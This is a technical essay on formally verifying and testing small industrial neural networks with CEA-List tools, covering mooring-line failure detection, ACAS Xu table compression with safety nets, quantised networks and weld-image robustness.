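For a simple change of units, CAISAR's approach makes verification harder than it needs to be. Vehicle rescales the property instead of the network, so the verifier gets the normalised problem. On the ACAS Xu test, that would presumably have let PyRAT prove six properties instead of two. An engineer who uses CAISAR can get the same effect by writing the property in normalised form, but this reopens the embedding gap.

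Merging is worthwhile when the property involves several models. Even a query that times out is useful, because it gives the developers of verifiers a concrete problem to work on, which Alberti and colleagues say is part of their purpose. But for an engineer who needs a proof today, CAISAR is likely to help mainly with properties of one small network, for which the underlying verifiers already work well.

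CAISAR's ability to translate specifications for many solvers remains an advantage. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, the 2026 paper on Vehicle, credits it with this ability but notes that CAISAR can't export results to interactive theorem provers.

Version 5.0 extended the language again by adding support for robustness over a whole input domain instead of around chosen examples. Its list of changes doesn't include VNN-LIB 2.0, though that format might improve the results more than any addition to the language. PyRAT completed 40 proofs on the competition's isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark. They concerned different properties and ran on different hardware, so they are only loosely comparable with CAISAR's timeouts, but PyRAT can evidently prove properties of two networks when the query specifies how they are related.

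## Verifying small industrial networks: mooring lines and collision avoidance

PyRAT works best on a single small network whose inputs are physical quantities, and two companies have provided such networks for verification. Technip Energies, an engineering company, had a network that detects when a floating offshore platform has lost a mooring line. Airbus wanted to replace most of the ACAS Xu lookup table with neural networks without changing the system's advice.

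### Detecting a broken mooring line

DNV GL (2019), a technical adviser to the oil and gas industry, counted more than 20 reported failures of permanent moorings over two decades. In the worst cases, vessels drifted off and their risers, the pipes from the seabed, ruptured.

Operators can detect a failure by measuring the angle or tension of every line, and Technip Energies' *Offshore Monitoring* (2025) advertises equipment for this. But sensors on the lines may fail over time and can be costly to replace, according to *An AI-Based Detection System for Mooring Line Failure*. Djoni Sidarta and colleagues therefore proposed a method in 2018 that needs only satellite positioning data from the vessel, with no measurements of wind or waves.

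The method works because mooring lines behave roughly like springs. A moored vessel sways slowly back and forth with a period of about

T = 2π √((m + mₐ)/k),

where m is the vessel's mass, mₐ is the "added mass" of the water that moves with it, and k is the stiffness of the moorings. If a broken line reduces k by 10%, the period becomes about 5% longer. Unfortunately, an 11% increase in m + mₐ has the same effect, so the detector has to know how heavily loaded the vessel is. It also needs the vessel's position, because the lines stiffen as the vessel moves away from its usual place. The average heading, or mean yaw, is another clue, since the remaining lines pull unevenly when one is missing. *Sensitivity Analysis of an ANN-Based System for Detection of Mooring Line Failure* names the same quantities: low-frequency periods and mean yaw, as they depend on position, mass and added mass.

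The network that PyRAT verified has seven inputs, three layers of 25 ReLUs and five outputs, one for each class, for a total of 1,630 weights and biases. Lemesle and colleagues don't list the inputs, but these are presumably the quantities above, some measured in more than one direction.

Lemesle and colleagues describe the four properties only as functional properties that allow large variations in the inputs, without giving their wording or saying who wrote them. Such a property could require, for example, that the network never classify the mooring as intact when the period is far too long for the vessel's mass and position.

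PyRAT proved all four properties, in about 95 seconds with input splitting and 6 seconds with hybrid zonotopes. Because the input ranges are wide, each proof covers far more than the neighbourhood of one recorded example. It also covers measurement errors, as long as the true and measured values both lie within the range. But it's hard to judge how useful the proofs are without the wording of the properties. A proof about the network also can't show that a real broken line changes the vessel's motion in the way the properties assume.

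According to CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022), Technip Energies wanted assurance that neural networks would work correctly, cope with imprecise sensor data and resist cyberattacks. The partnership was continuing at the end of 2022 and aimed to make PyRAT faster and more accurate on high-definition images. CEA-List doesn't say whether the company used the mooring network on a platform. CEA-List's *PyRAT wins formal verification competition* calls the project a "safety assessment", and the public evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

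### The ACAS Xu table as a specification

For ACAS Xu, the lookup table already gives the intended advisory for each situation it lists, so nobody has to devise a separate set of requirements. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, de Grancey and colleagues developed the method that Airbus later followed with PyRAT. They argue that the ten properties of Katz and colleagues have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard and are not enough for certification. They instead require the system to always agree with the table.

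They want to replace the table because it takes up about 4 gigabytes. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

Damour and colleagues wanted their networks to memorise the whole table, so they trained them on all of it and measured their accuracy on the same data. Testing on the training data would normally be a mistake, because a network can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones.

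An aircraft is almost never exactly at a point listed in the table, though, so the check also has to cover the space in between:

1. Cut the range of each input at the values listed in the table. This divides the input space into boxes, or cells, with a table entry at every corner.
2. Collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners of one cell.
3. Find every advisory that the network can give anywhere inside that cell.
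4. Accept the cell if all the network's advisories are among those from the corners.

In symbols, a cell C passes if

decisions_N(C) ⊆ decisions_LUT(C),

where N is the network and LUT the lookup table.

The full input space has about 36.8 million cells. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by fixing the aircraft's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and by considering only encounters with no vertical separation. This leaves the distance and the two angles, so each cell is a three-dimensional box with eight corners. They justify the fixed speeds as the worst case "most of the time", which is weaker than a proof for all speeds.

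Suppose all eight corners of a cell say "strong left". The network must then give "strong left" its lowest score at every point x in the cell:

N(x)_SL < N(x)_a for each of the other four advisories a.

PyRAT can prove this by bounding four differences between outputs. About 87% of the cells are of this simple kind.

If six corners say "strong left" and two say "weak left", the network may choose either. Each of the other three advisories must then score worse than at least one of these two:

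min(N(x)_SL, N(x)_WL) < N(x)_a.

This can be harder to prove in one pass, because "strong left" may have the lowest score in one part of the cell and "weak left" in another. PyRAT may have to split the cell to separate those parts.

The rule for mixed cells is reasonable, since the table has no entries between the corners. But it allows the network to output "strong left" right next to a corner where the table gives "weak left". Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs are guaranteed to be exactly the same as the table's, which is too strong a claim for about 13% of the cells.

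### Networks with 8-bit integers

Airbus and CEA-List applied this method to quantised networks, which store most of their numbers as 8-bit integers. Quantisation changes the function a network computes, so a proof about the original doesn't apply to the quantised version, and PyRAT has to analyse that version directly.

An 8-bit integer q stands for the value

v ≈ s(q − z),

where the scale s is a floating-point number and z is an integer offset. To compute a layer, the processor multiplies integers and adds up the products in a wider integer format. This step has no rounding error, and the order of the additions doesn't matter. The processor then multiplies each sum by a floating-point scale and rounds the result to an 8-bit integer for the next layer.

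If a sum ranges from −33 to 180 over one cell and the scale is 0.01, the result before rounding lies in [−0.33, 1.8]. PyRAT's zonotope adds a noise symbol of weight ½ to account for the rounding and gets [−0.83, 2.3]. The box domain rounds the two endpoints and gets [0, 2], which is exact here.

The remaining floating-point step can still turn an error in the eighth digit into a difference of a whole unit. If the sum is 150, multiplying it by the scale 0.01 should give 1.5, but a 32-bit floating-point number can't store 0.01 exactly and holds about 0.0099999998 instead. Exact arithmetic with this stored scale gives 1.49999997, which rounds to 1. A processor with 32-bit arithmetic first rounds the product to 1.5 and then, by the usual rule for ties, to 2.

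Lemesle and colleagues write that PyRAT handles this by also representing the error of the remaining floating-point operations. In the example, PyRAT's enclosure has to contain both 1 and 2. There are far fewer of these operations than in an ordinary network, so most of the rounding problem disappears with the floating-point additions.

Quantised networks require more noise symbols, because almost every node can need one for its rounding. Splitting the input into smaller cells doesn't steadily reduce this noise, but Lemesle and colleagues report that it still helped PyRAT in the Airbus work.

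### Switching between the network and the table

The network can still be used if some cells fail the check. The engineers store those cells with their table entries in a "safety net". In flight, the system must decide every second. Each time, it first checks whether the current situation lies in a stored cell. If so, it takes the advisory from the table. Otherwise, it runs the network.

This design suits an incomplete verifier well. A cell goes into the safety net if PyRAT either refutes the property or can't decide it, so an "Unknown" result uses a few more bytes of memory but doesn't reduce safety. A false proof would be serious, because the system would use the network's advice in a cell where that advice is wrong.

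Lemesle and colleagues report that Airbus built a hybrid system from the 8-bit networks and PyRAT's proofs, but they don't give the share of cells proved, the running time or the memory saved. The 2021 study gives figures, but for 32-bit networks and other verifiers. Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly on all 304,000 cells, which took 14 to 16 minutes for each of three network designs. They then ran the complete verifiers Reluplex and Planet on the undecided cells, which took another 48 to 63 hours. Most of that time was spent on regions where the table's instruction is to turn.

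The full space has 121 times as many cells, so the same procedure would take at least eight months on the same equipment. But each cell is a separate problem, so many machines could share the work.

The published sizes for their two chosen designs don't agree:

| | Six hidden layers of 50 nodes | Layers that shrink from 128 to 16 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the table | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Networks, according to Christensen and colleagues | 122 MB | 218 MB |
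| Safety net, according to Christensen and colleagues | 162 kB | 39 kB |
| Safety net, according to Damour and colleagues | 4.1 kB | 4.0 kB |

Damour and colleagues store each failed cell as two corner points, which takes 24 bytes. The 162 kB would therefore correspond to 6,750 failed cells, and the 4.1 kB to about 170. Even with 6,750 failed cells, the network would handle nearly 98% of the cells. With the network design of Katz and colleagues, the safety net grew to 974 kB, or about 13% of the cells, so its size depends a good deal on the choice of network.

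The 122 MB figure looks wrong. A network with six hidden layers of 50 nodes has about 13,300 parameters, which take 53 kB, so 45 such networks would need about 2.4 MB. Damour and colleagues also describe the safety net as an order of magnitude smaller than the networks, which fits its size of 162 kB if the networks take 2.4 MB. In either case, the system is far smaller than 4 GB. If cells failed at the same rate at all speeds, the list of failed cells would grow to about 33 MB, which would still fit in a flight computer. Eight-bit weights would cut the networks to a quarter of their size.

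The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because a network could score well at long range by always answering "clear of conflict". This is the table's answer in 95% of cases at distances above 10,000 feet, but in only 15% below 5,000 feet. Damour and colleagues found that their networks also became less accurate at short range. The safety net therefore has to compensate for the network's errors in close encounters, where a wrong turn could cause a collision.

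Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets differently, for two simplified open-source systems. They ran the network at every point of the table's grid and stored the points where its answer was wrong. With three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes, the network got at least 97% of the entries right. The horizontal system is almost three orders of magnitude smaller than its table, and the vertical system is more than one order of magnitude smaller.

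This needs no verifier, but it guarantees the advice only at the grid points. A verifier like PyRAT also covers the space between them. Quantisation could shrink that advantage. If a network's inputs are also 8-bit integers, three inputs allow only 256³, or about 16.8 million, combinations, and a computer could try them all. Five inputs allow about a trillion, which makes a proof much more attractive.

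### The case for certification

To certify an aircraft system, a manufacturer has to convince the authorities that the system meets the regulations, usually by following standards the authorities accept. The existing standards are DO-178C for software, DO-254 for hardware and ARP4754A for whole systems. They fit neural networks badly because an engineer can't trace an individual weight back to a requirement.

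A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing a standard to fill the gap, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Pagetti (2023), who co-wrote the 2021 study, places it between the system standard and the software and hardware standards. It covers data, model design, verification, error mitigation and the definition of operating conditions. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's development process as W-shaped, with a first V for design and validation and a second for implementation and verification on the target hardware.

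Damour and colleagues organise their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument of 120 elements that links each claim to the reasoning and evidence behind it. The part on robustness requires engineers to identify and mitigate every real situation in which the network is unreliable. Formal verification identifies the cells where the network could be unreliable, and the system mitigates the risk by switching to the table there. The proofs therefore support a specific claim in the argument, and the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the network is right everywhere.

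Ordinary tests could not support the same claim, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence across the whole range of operating conditions, as Christensen and colleagues point out.

Verifying the 8-bit network also helps with the second V, because this network is closer to what the aircraft would run. But engineers still have to show that the compiled program matches the file PyRAT analysed, and that the program that switches between the network and the table works. An authority would presumably also want evidence that PyRAT is reliable.

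In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) turned the argument into reusable patterns for the new standard. Some of these researchers sat on the committee, but the group warns that the patterns are a free interpretation of a draft and may have to change.

The standard has since been delayed repeatedly. EUROCAE first aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment on 1 August of that year, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. EASA is also still revising its own guidance, and was collecting comments on a new issue of its AI concept paper until August 2026. The Airbus work therefore shows how a manufacturer might argue for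 certification, but there is no finished standard yet against which an authority could approve it.

### Faults in the table and the sensors

A hybrid system that matches the table reproduces the table's mistakes. Damour and colleagues reply that the table is part of the ACAS Xu standard and recognised by the authorities, so it counts as the requirement. This is reasonable, since anyone who installs the original table relies on it just as much. Their assurance case also includes a "defeater", an explicit doubt about whether the standardised table is enough, which they answer with simulated encounters that compare the hybrid system with the original table.

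Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined the advice itself in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). They studied the large-aircraft version of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. They identified the geometric configurations in which its advice is safe and proved this under precise assumptions about how the aircraft move. A similar result for the ACAS Xu table would also apply to the hybrid system wherever the two give the same advice.

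The cell-by-cell check also covers only one decision at a time, whereas an encounter is a sequence of decisions in which each turn changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters and found the early networks unsafe. Those networks had no safety net, so the result doesn't show that the hybrid system is unsafe. But in mixed cells the hybrid system can choose an advisory that differs from the table's, which puts the aircraft on a different path. Damour and colleagues planned to add simulation and reachability analysis of the whole subsystem, which is the right level at which to look for such effects.

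Even a perfect table would not protect against sensor faults. If the sensors place an intruder on the left when it is on the right, the system gives the correct advice for the reported position, and the proof remains valid. For small errors, engineers could enlarge each cell by the greatest expected error and check that the advice stays acceptable throughout, but this would not cover a frozen sensor or an intruder the sensors miss. Engineers would have to deal with these faults in the system-level part of the assurance case, where ARP4754A applies, for instance by comparing independent sensors. The mooring network has the same weakness if its satellite receiver fails.

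A more basic objection is that the network may be unnecessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the table into a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. The graph reproduces every table entry exactly, and engineers can check operational properties directly on it. Boniol and colleagues argue that neural networks inevitably introduce errors and complicate verification. The argument is strong when a system's correct behaviour is already written down in full, and the hybrid design would then have to use less memory or run faster to be worth choosing. The mooring network has no such table, so engineers must rely on properties they write themselves.

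## Verifying and testing industrial image classifiers

For a network that classifies photographs of welds as OK or KO (defective), nobody can write down which pixel values make a good weld. Engineers can't compare the network with a table, as Airbus could, or state requirements as physical quantities, as Technip Energies could. They use local robustness instead, with ε as the largest permitted change to any pixel.

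Renault brought the weld problem to Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI. The programme had nearly 50 partners, according to IRT SystemX's *IA de confiance* (2025), and produced an engineering method and a catalogue of tools. Confiance.ai's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* explains that Renault wants more reliable inspection of weld seams, which human operators still do, partly for legal reasons. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* lists the robustness of Renault's weld images among PyRAT's use cases.

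### 150,528 inputs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and Lemesle and colleagues note that industrial users may consider such an image small.

PyRAT normally gives each input its own noise symbol. In a common design, the first layer produces 64 maps of 112 by 112 values. A zonotope that stored a weight for every symbol in every value would need about 121 billion weights, or 483 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. A box needs only two numbers per value, about 6 megabytes in total. Most of the zonotope's weights are zero at this stage because each value depends on a small window of the image, but the windows grow with each layer until a single value may depend on the whole image.

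PyRAT's developers therefore had to reduce its memory use and move the computation to a GPU, where the sound rounding mode can't be used. They don't explain how they saved memory. One way PyRAT can do so is by merging noise symbols, which loses some precision.

### Training for easier proofs

The Confiance.ai work also changed the networks. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a "loss", which measures how bad the network's scores are. With two classes, let d be the right class's score minus the other class's score. The usual loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is small when d is large.

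Training with interval bounds replaces d by a worst case. It pushes the whole box of permitted images through the network with interval arithmetic and takes the lowest difference that the intervals allow:

worst-case loss = ln(1 + e^(−d_low)).

Two tiny networks show the effect. Both take inputs x₁ and x₂ and compute h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Network B returns d = h. Network A computes h in two separate nodes, h₁ and h₂, and returns d = 5h₁ − 4h₂. Both networks compute the same function, so they are equally accurate. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, both return d = 1 and have a loss of 0.31.

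If each input may change by 0.1, h lies in [0.8, 1.2]. Interval arithmetic then gives these results:

| Network | Lowest d according to the intervals | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 1.2 = −0.8 | 1.17 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.37 |

Training on the worst-case loss favours weights like B's, for which the PyRAT domain that needs the least computation can prove robustness in one pass. Zonotopes would prove both networks robust here because the two copies of h cancel, but they cancel only partially in a deep network with many unstable ReLUs. Durand notes that enclosures tend to be particularly imprecise for networks trained without a robustness goal.

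Some newer methods train on a smaller box centred on an adversarial example inside the permitted region. This constrains the network less, but the training bounds no longer cover every permitted image, so a verifier still has to check the whole region after training.

Lemesle and colleagues describe Confiance.ai's training as based on abstract interpretation and cite a method for deep residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. They don't say whether the training used plain intervals. The resulting models reached 95% accuracy on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and PyRAT proved them robust to small changes on more than 90% of the test images. On a competition network for the much smaller CIFAR-100 images, PyRAT had proved robustness for only 32 of 100 images.

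If 95% of the answers are right and 90% are provably robust, the share that is both could be as low as 85%.

These figures come from a March 2024 Confiance.ai benchmark. The PyRAT paper doesn't name the dataset, so the images may or may not be Renault's welds. It also omits the perturbation size, ε, and the accuracy of an ordinary network on the same task. The 90% is hard to interpret without ε, since almost any classifier is robust to a small enough change.

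A large ε can conflict with accuracy. Suppose a hairline crack changes no pixel by more than 6 brightness levels out of 256, and ε is 4 levels. The box around the photograph of the cracked weld then overlaps the box around the same photograph without the crack. A network that is robust on both photographs must classify them the same way, so it misclassifies one of them. No training method can avoid this. For weld inspection, engineers would need to choose ε well below the contrast of the faintest defect that matters.

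Eclipse Aidge's public tutorial *Robustness Verification and the effect of Post Training Quantization* describes a comparable experiment in more detail. It compares an ordinary network with a robustly trained one at ε = 4/256. Both classify 98.96% of the test images correctly. However, the ordinary network stopped training after 11 epochs (passes through the data), when it matched the robust one's accuracy of about 97.5% on the training images. The experiment is therefore useful for comparing robustness at equal accuracy, but not for measuring how much robust training reduces accuracy.

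### Metamorphic tests with AIMOS

Blurring a photograph can easily change its pixels by more than a robustness proof allows. If two neighbouring pixels at the edge of a weld have brightness 200 and 50, averaging them changes each by 75 levels. A proof for changes of up to ε = 4 levels per pixel doesn't cover that image, although a slightly unfocused camera is a more likely problem in a factory than a carefully chosen change to every pixel.

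CEA-List has a separate tool for such cases, AIMOS (AI Metamorphism Observing Software). Metamorphic testing transforms an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. Tambon and colleagues (2021) give the example of a mug, which remains a mug if someone blurs the picture or changes its contrast. The tester doesn't need to know what the picture shows, because if the network gives different answers before and after the change, at least one of them is wrong.

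ACAS Xu has a less obvious relation of this kind. Suppose an intruder is 30 degrees to the left and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". If the network advises "strong right", it should advise "strong left" for the mirror image, where the intruder is 30 degrees to the right and its relative heading is reversed. AIMOS can generate the mirrored input, swap left and right in the expected answer, and count how often the network's output matches it.

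CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, an article from April 2023, reports such a test for Airbus. Of the 45 networks, 42 were more than 95% stable and the other three only 60% to 70%. An average can easily hide weak networks like these. Girard-Satabin and colleagues had published averages for each previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 89.7% |
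| Weak left | 95.9% |
| Weak right | 99.6% |
| Strong left | 95.3% |
| Strong right | 99.8% |

The difference between left and right is odd. A full mirror image also turns a previous "weak left" into a previous "weak right", so the tester has to compare one network with the other, which would give the same percentage for both on a symmetric set of encounters. Judging by the published figures, AIMOS may have compared each network with itself. If so, the test used the wrong metamorphic relation, and some of the disagreements may be correct behaviour, because the networks are designed to favour repeating the previous advisory.

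For Renault, CEA-List used AIMOS on photographs of rear-axle welds. It generated versions with different focus and exposure, measured how far image quality could fall before each model's answers became inaccurate, and ranked the models by stability. The disturbances had to stay within limits set in advance, because a strong enough blur erases a crack and the network can't be expected to detect it. Renault planned to add AIMOS to its quality control process.

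A stable model can still be inaccurate. A network that classified every photograph as "OK" would be perfectly stable, and PyRAT could prove it robust for any ε. Both tools' results therefore need to be reported with the model's accuracy.

AIMOS can test any transformation that someone can program, on networks too large for PyRAT, but a network that passes at two levels of blur could still fail at a level in between. A PyRAT proof covers every point in the box of inputs it analyzes, but no points outside that box.

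Some realistic changes fit into a proof after all. CEA-List writes that PyRAT can verify that a road-sign classifier still works in low light or rain. It doesn't explain how, but a uniform change of brightness is simple to describe:

x′ = x₀ + b, with b in [−B, B],

where the same b applies to every pixel. If an engineer adds this formula to the front of the network, b becomes its only input. PyRAT then starts with one noise symbol instead of 150,528 and can split the range of b when the result is inconclusive. Blending a photograph with a blurred copy in varying proportions works the same way. Rain is much harder, because each drop changes a different part of the picture.

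### Patch attacks and PARTICUL

In a patch attack, an attacker puts a printed pattern next to an object, which changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest as they were.

In principle, PyRAT could let every pixel under the patch take any value. But a patch of 40 by 40 pixels contains 4,800 colour values, and letting each vary over its full range would probably leave many ReLUs unstable. The patch could also be in any of 185² = 34,225 positions, and each would need its own proof.

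CEA-List's *Countering threats to artificial intelligence systems*, published in October 2025, pairs PyRAT with another of its tools, PARTICUL. PARTICUL learns without labels to detect parts that recur in a dataset, such as wheels or windscreens in pictures of vehicles. For each new image, it gives a confidence score for the presence of those parts. If the classifier labels an image as a lorry but the detectors find no lorry parts, the system can raise an alarm.

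PyRAT runs at the end of training and gives guarantees against small, bounded changes. PARTICUL can also monitor the system in operation and covers a wider range of attacks, but its evidence is empirical. The article reports no detection rate or number of false alarms. An attacker who knew about the detectors might be able to design a patch that fools them too. Developers can also use both tools' results to decide how to retrain the classifier.

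The combination won an award from the French armed forces ministry. ActuIA's *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge* describes the danger as an altered image that makes a network mistake a civilian vehicle for a hostile one.

### Robustness and new scenes

A more basic objection to local robustness is that even proofs for ten thousand test images cover almost none of the images the network will see in the factory. A second photograph of the same weld, taken with the camera one pixel further to the left, would probably fall outside the box around the first one, because the pixels along every edge would change by more than ε. A photograph of a different weld is even further away.

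One statistical reply is that if the test images are a random sample of what the camera sees, the proportion proved robust is also an estimate for future images. With 900 proofs on 1,000 images, the proportion in production would very likely lie between 88% and 92%. This works reasonably well for a fixed camera on a production line, as long as the lighting and the type of steel stay the same. It works much less well for a car on an open road, because no test set is a fair sample of everything that can happen there.

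Box analysis is fast, so an inspection system whose network was trained on interval bounds could also attempt a proof for each new photograph as it arrives and send the undecided ones to a human. But such a proof only establishes that the answer is stable, and a network may give a very stable but wrong answer for an object it has never seen.

A monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) propose online monitoring for models when formally demonstrating their performance and safety is not feasible. Safety engineers already use monitors in other systems, but had to adapt the technique to AI. PARTICUL's part detectors could serve as monitors, and CEA-List's researchers have studied a similar use of patterns to recognise images unlike the training data.

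These replies justify using local robustness as one piece of evidence, but I doubt they would satisfy someone who needs a guarantee about new scenes.

 

Stellantis, another car maker, reached a similar view in a separate project on self-driving software that learns by trial and error. In IRT SystemX's *Evaluating the robustness of driving models for the autonomous vehicle* (2025), the company says that formal verification "is still an open question" despite some progress. In practice, it benefited more from training against adversarial attacks and from a simulator for unlikely situations.

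### From requirement to report

Together, CEA-List's tools cover most of the path from a requirement to a working system:

| Stage | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirement | CAISAR | A formal property, for example robustness for every image in a dataset |
| Train the network | Training with interval bounds | A network with tighter enclosures |
| Look for failures | Adversarial attacks, AIMOS | Images that break the property, stability rates |
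| Attempt a proof | PyRAT, alone or through CAISAR | Images proved, refuted or undecided |
| Report | CAISAR | The verifiers' collected answers |
| Monitor in operation | PARTICUL | A confidence score for each new image |

Khedher, Awadid and colleagues recommend a shorter version to industry in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (2024). Engineers first attempt a formal proof. If that is infeasible, they attack the network, and if the attacks succeed, they try to make it more robust. Later, however, the paper advises starting with the attacks, because a proof attempt is premature if an attack can break the network. That order makes more sense, and PyRAT follows it.

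A typical attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, and brings it back into the permitted box after each step. This requires the network's weights. An attacker without them can estimate the direction from the network's outputs, but the simplest method takes two queries per input value, or 301,056 queries for one step on a 224 by 224 colour image. Practical attacks therefore sample a few values at a time.

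Some of the defences that Khedher and colleagues list are more useful than others for preparing a network for formal verification. Adding noisy copies of the training images may make the network more stable. Gradient masking only hides the direction that an attacker would follow, so images that fool the network can still exist, in which case PyRAT could not prove that the network is robust. Khedher and colleagues leave applying their pipeline to real industrial cases for future work.

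There is little public evidence of CAISAR's industrial use. CEA-List names weld inspection at Renault as one deployment, but gives neither the properties nor the results. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also mention an industrial model that combines a neural network with a support vector machine, which would suit CAISAR, but state that they cannot discuss it further. The other users CEA-List names are at the Technical University of Dortmund and the University of Edinburgh.

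### DeepGreen, SAIF and TRUMPET

DeepGreen, which CEA leads, is one of three later projects that continue parts of this work. It concerns networks on embedded devices, and CEA-List planned to use CAISAR in it. DeepGreen also helped to fund PyRAT, whose developers intend to work with the Aidge platform on networks that mix integers and floating-point numbers. Engineers would have to verify the quantised version of an image classifier directly, as with Airbus's networks.

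SAIF, a French research project, is more theoretical. In slides on its part of the project, CEA (2023) lists work on transformers and other newer architectures, on certified training, and on the connection between verification and explanation. Durand's thesis, prepared at CEA and the French research institute Inria, covers the last two subjects. Durand found that combining certified and adversarial training can make networks more resistant to attacks in practice. In some settings, the combination also prevents "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained against a simple one-step attack suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones.

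The thesis also uses robustness to explain a classifier's answer. An explanation here is a set of pixels such that, as long as they keep their values, the others can change by up to ε without changing the answer. For a weld, these pixels would ideally lie on the seam and not on the background. But if the network is robust to changes in all pixels at once, the empty set is enough and the explanation is useless. Durand therefore trains the network to be robust only to changes in selected subsets of the pixels, and tests the resulting explanations on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

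Lemesle and colleagues report that they are using PyRAT in medicine to verify the local robustness of privacy-enhanced networks, but they have not given any results. This work is part of TRUMPET, a European project on privacy technology for data held at several sites.
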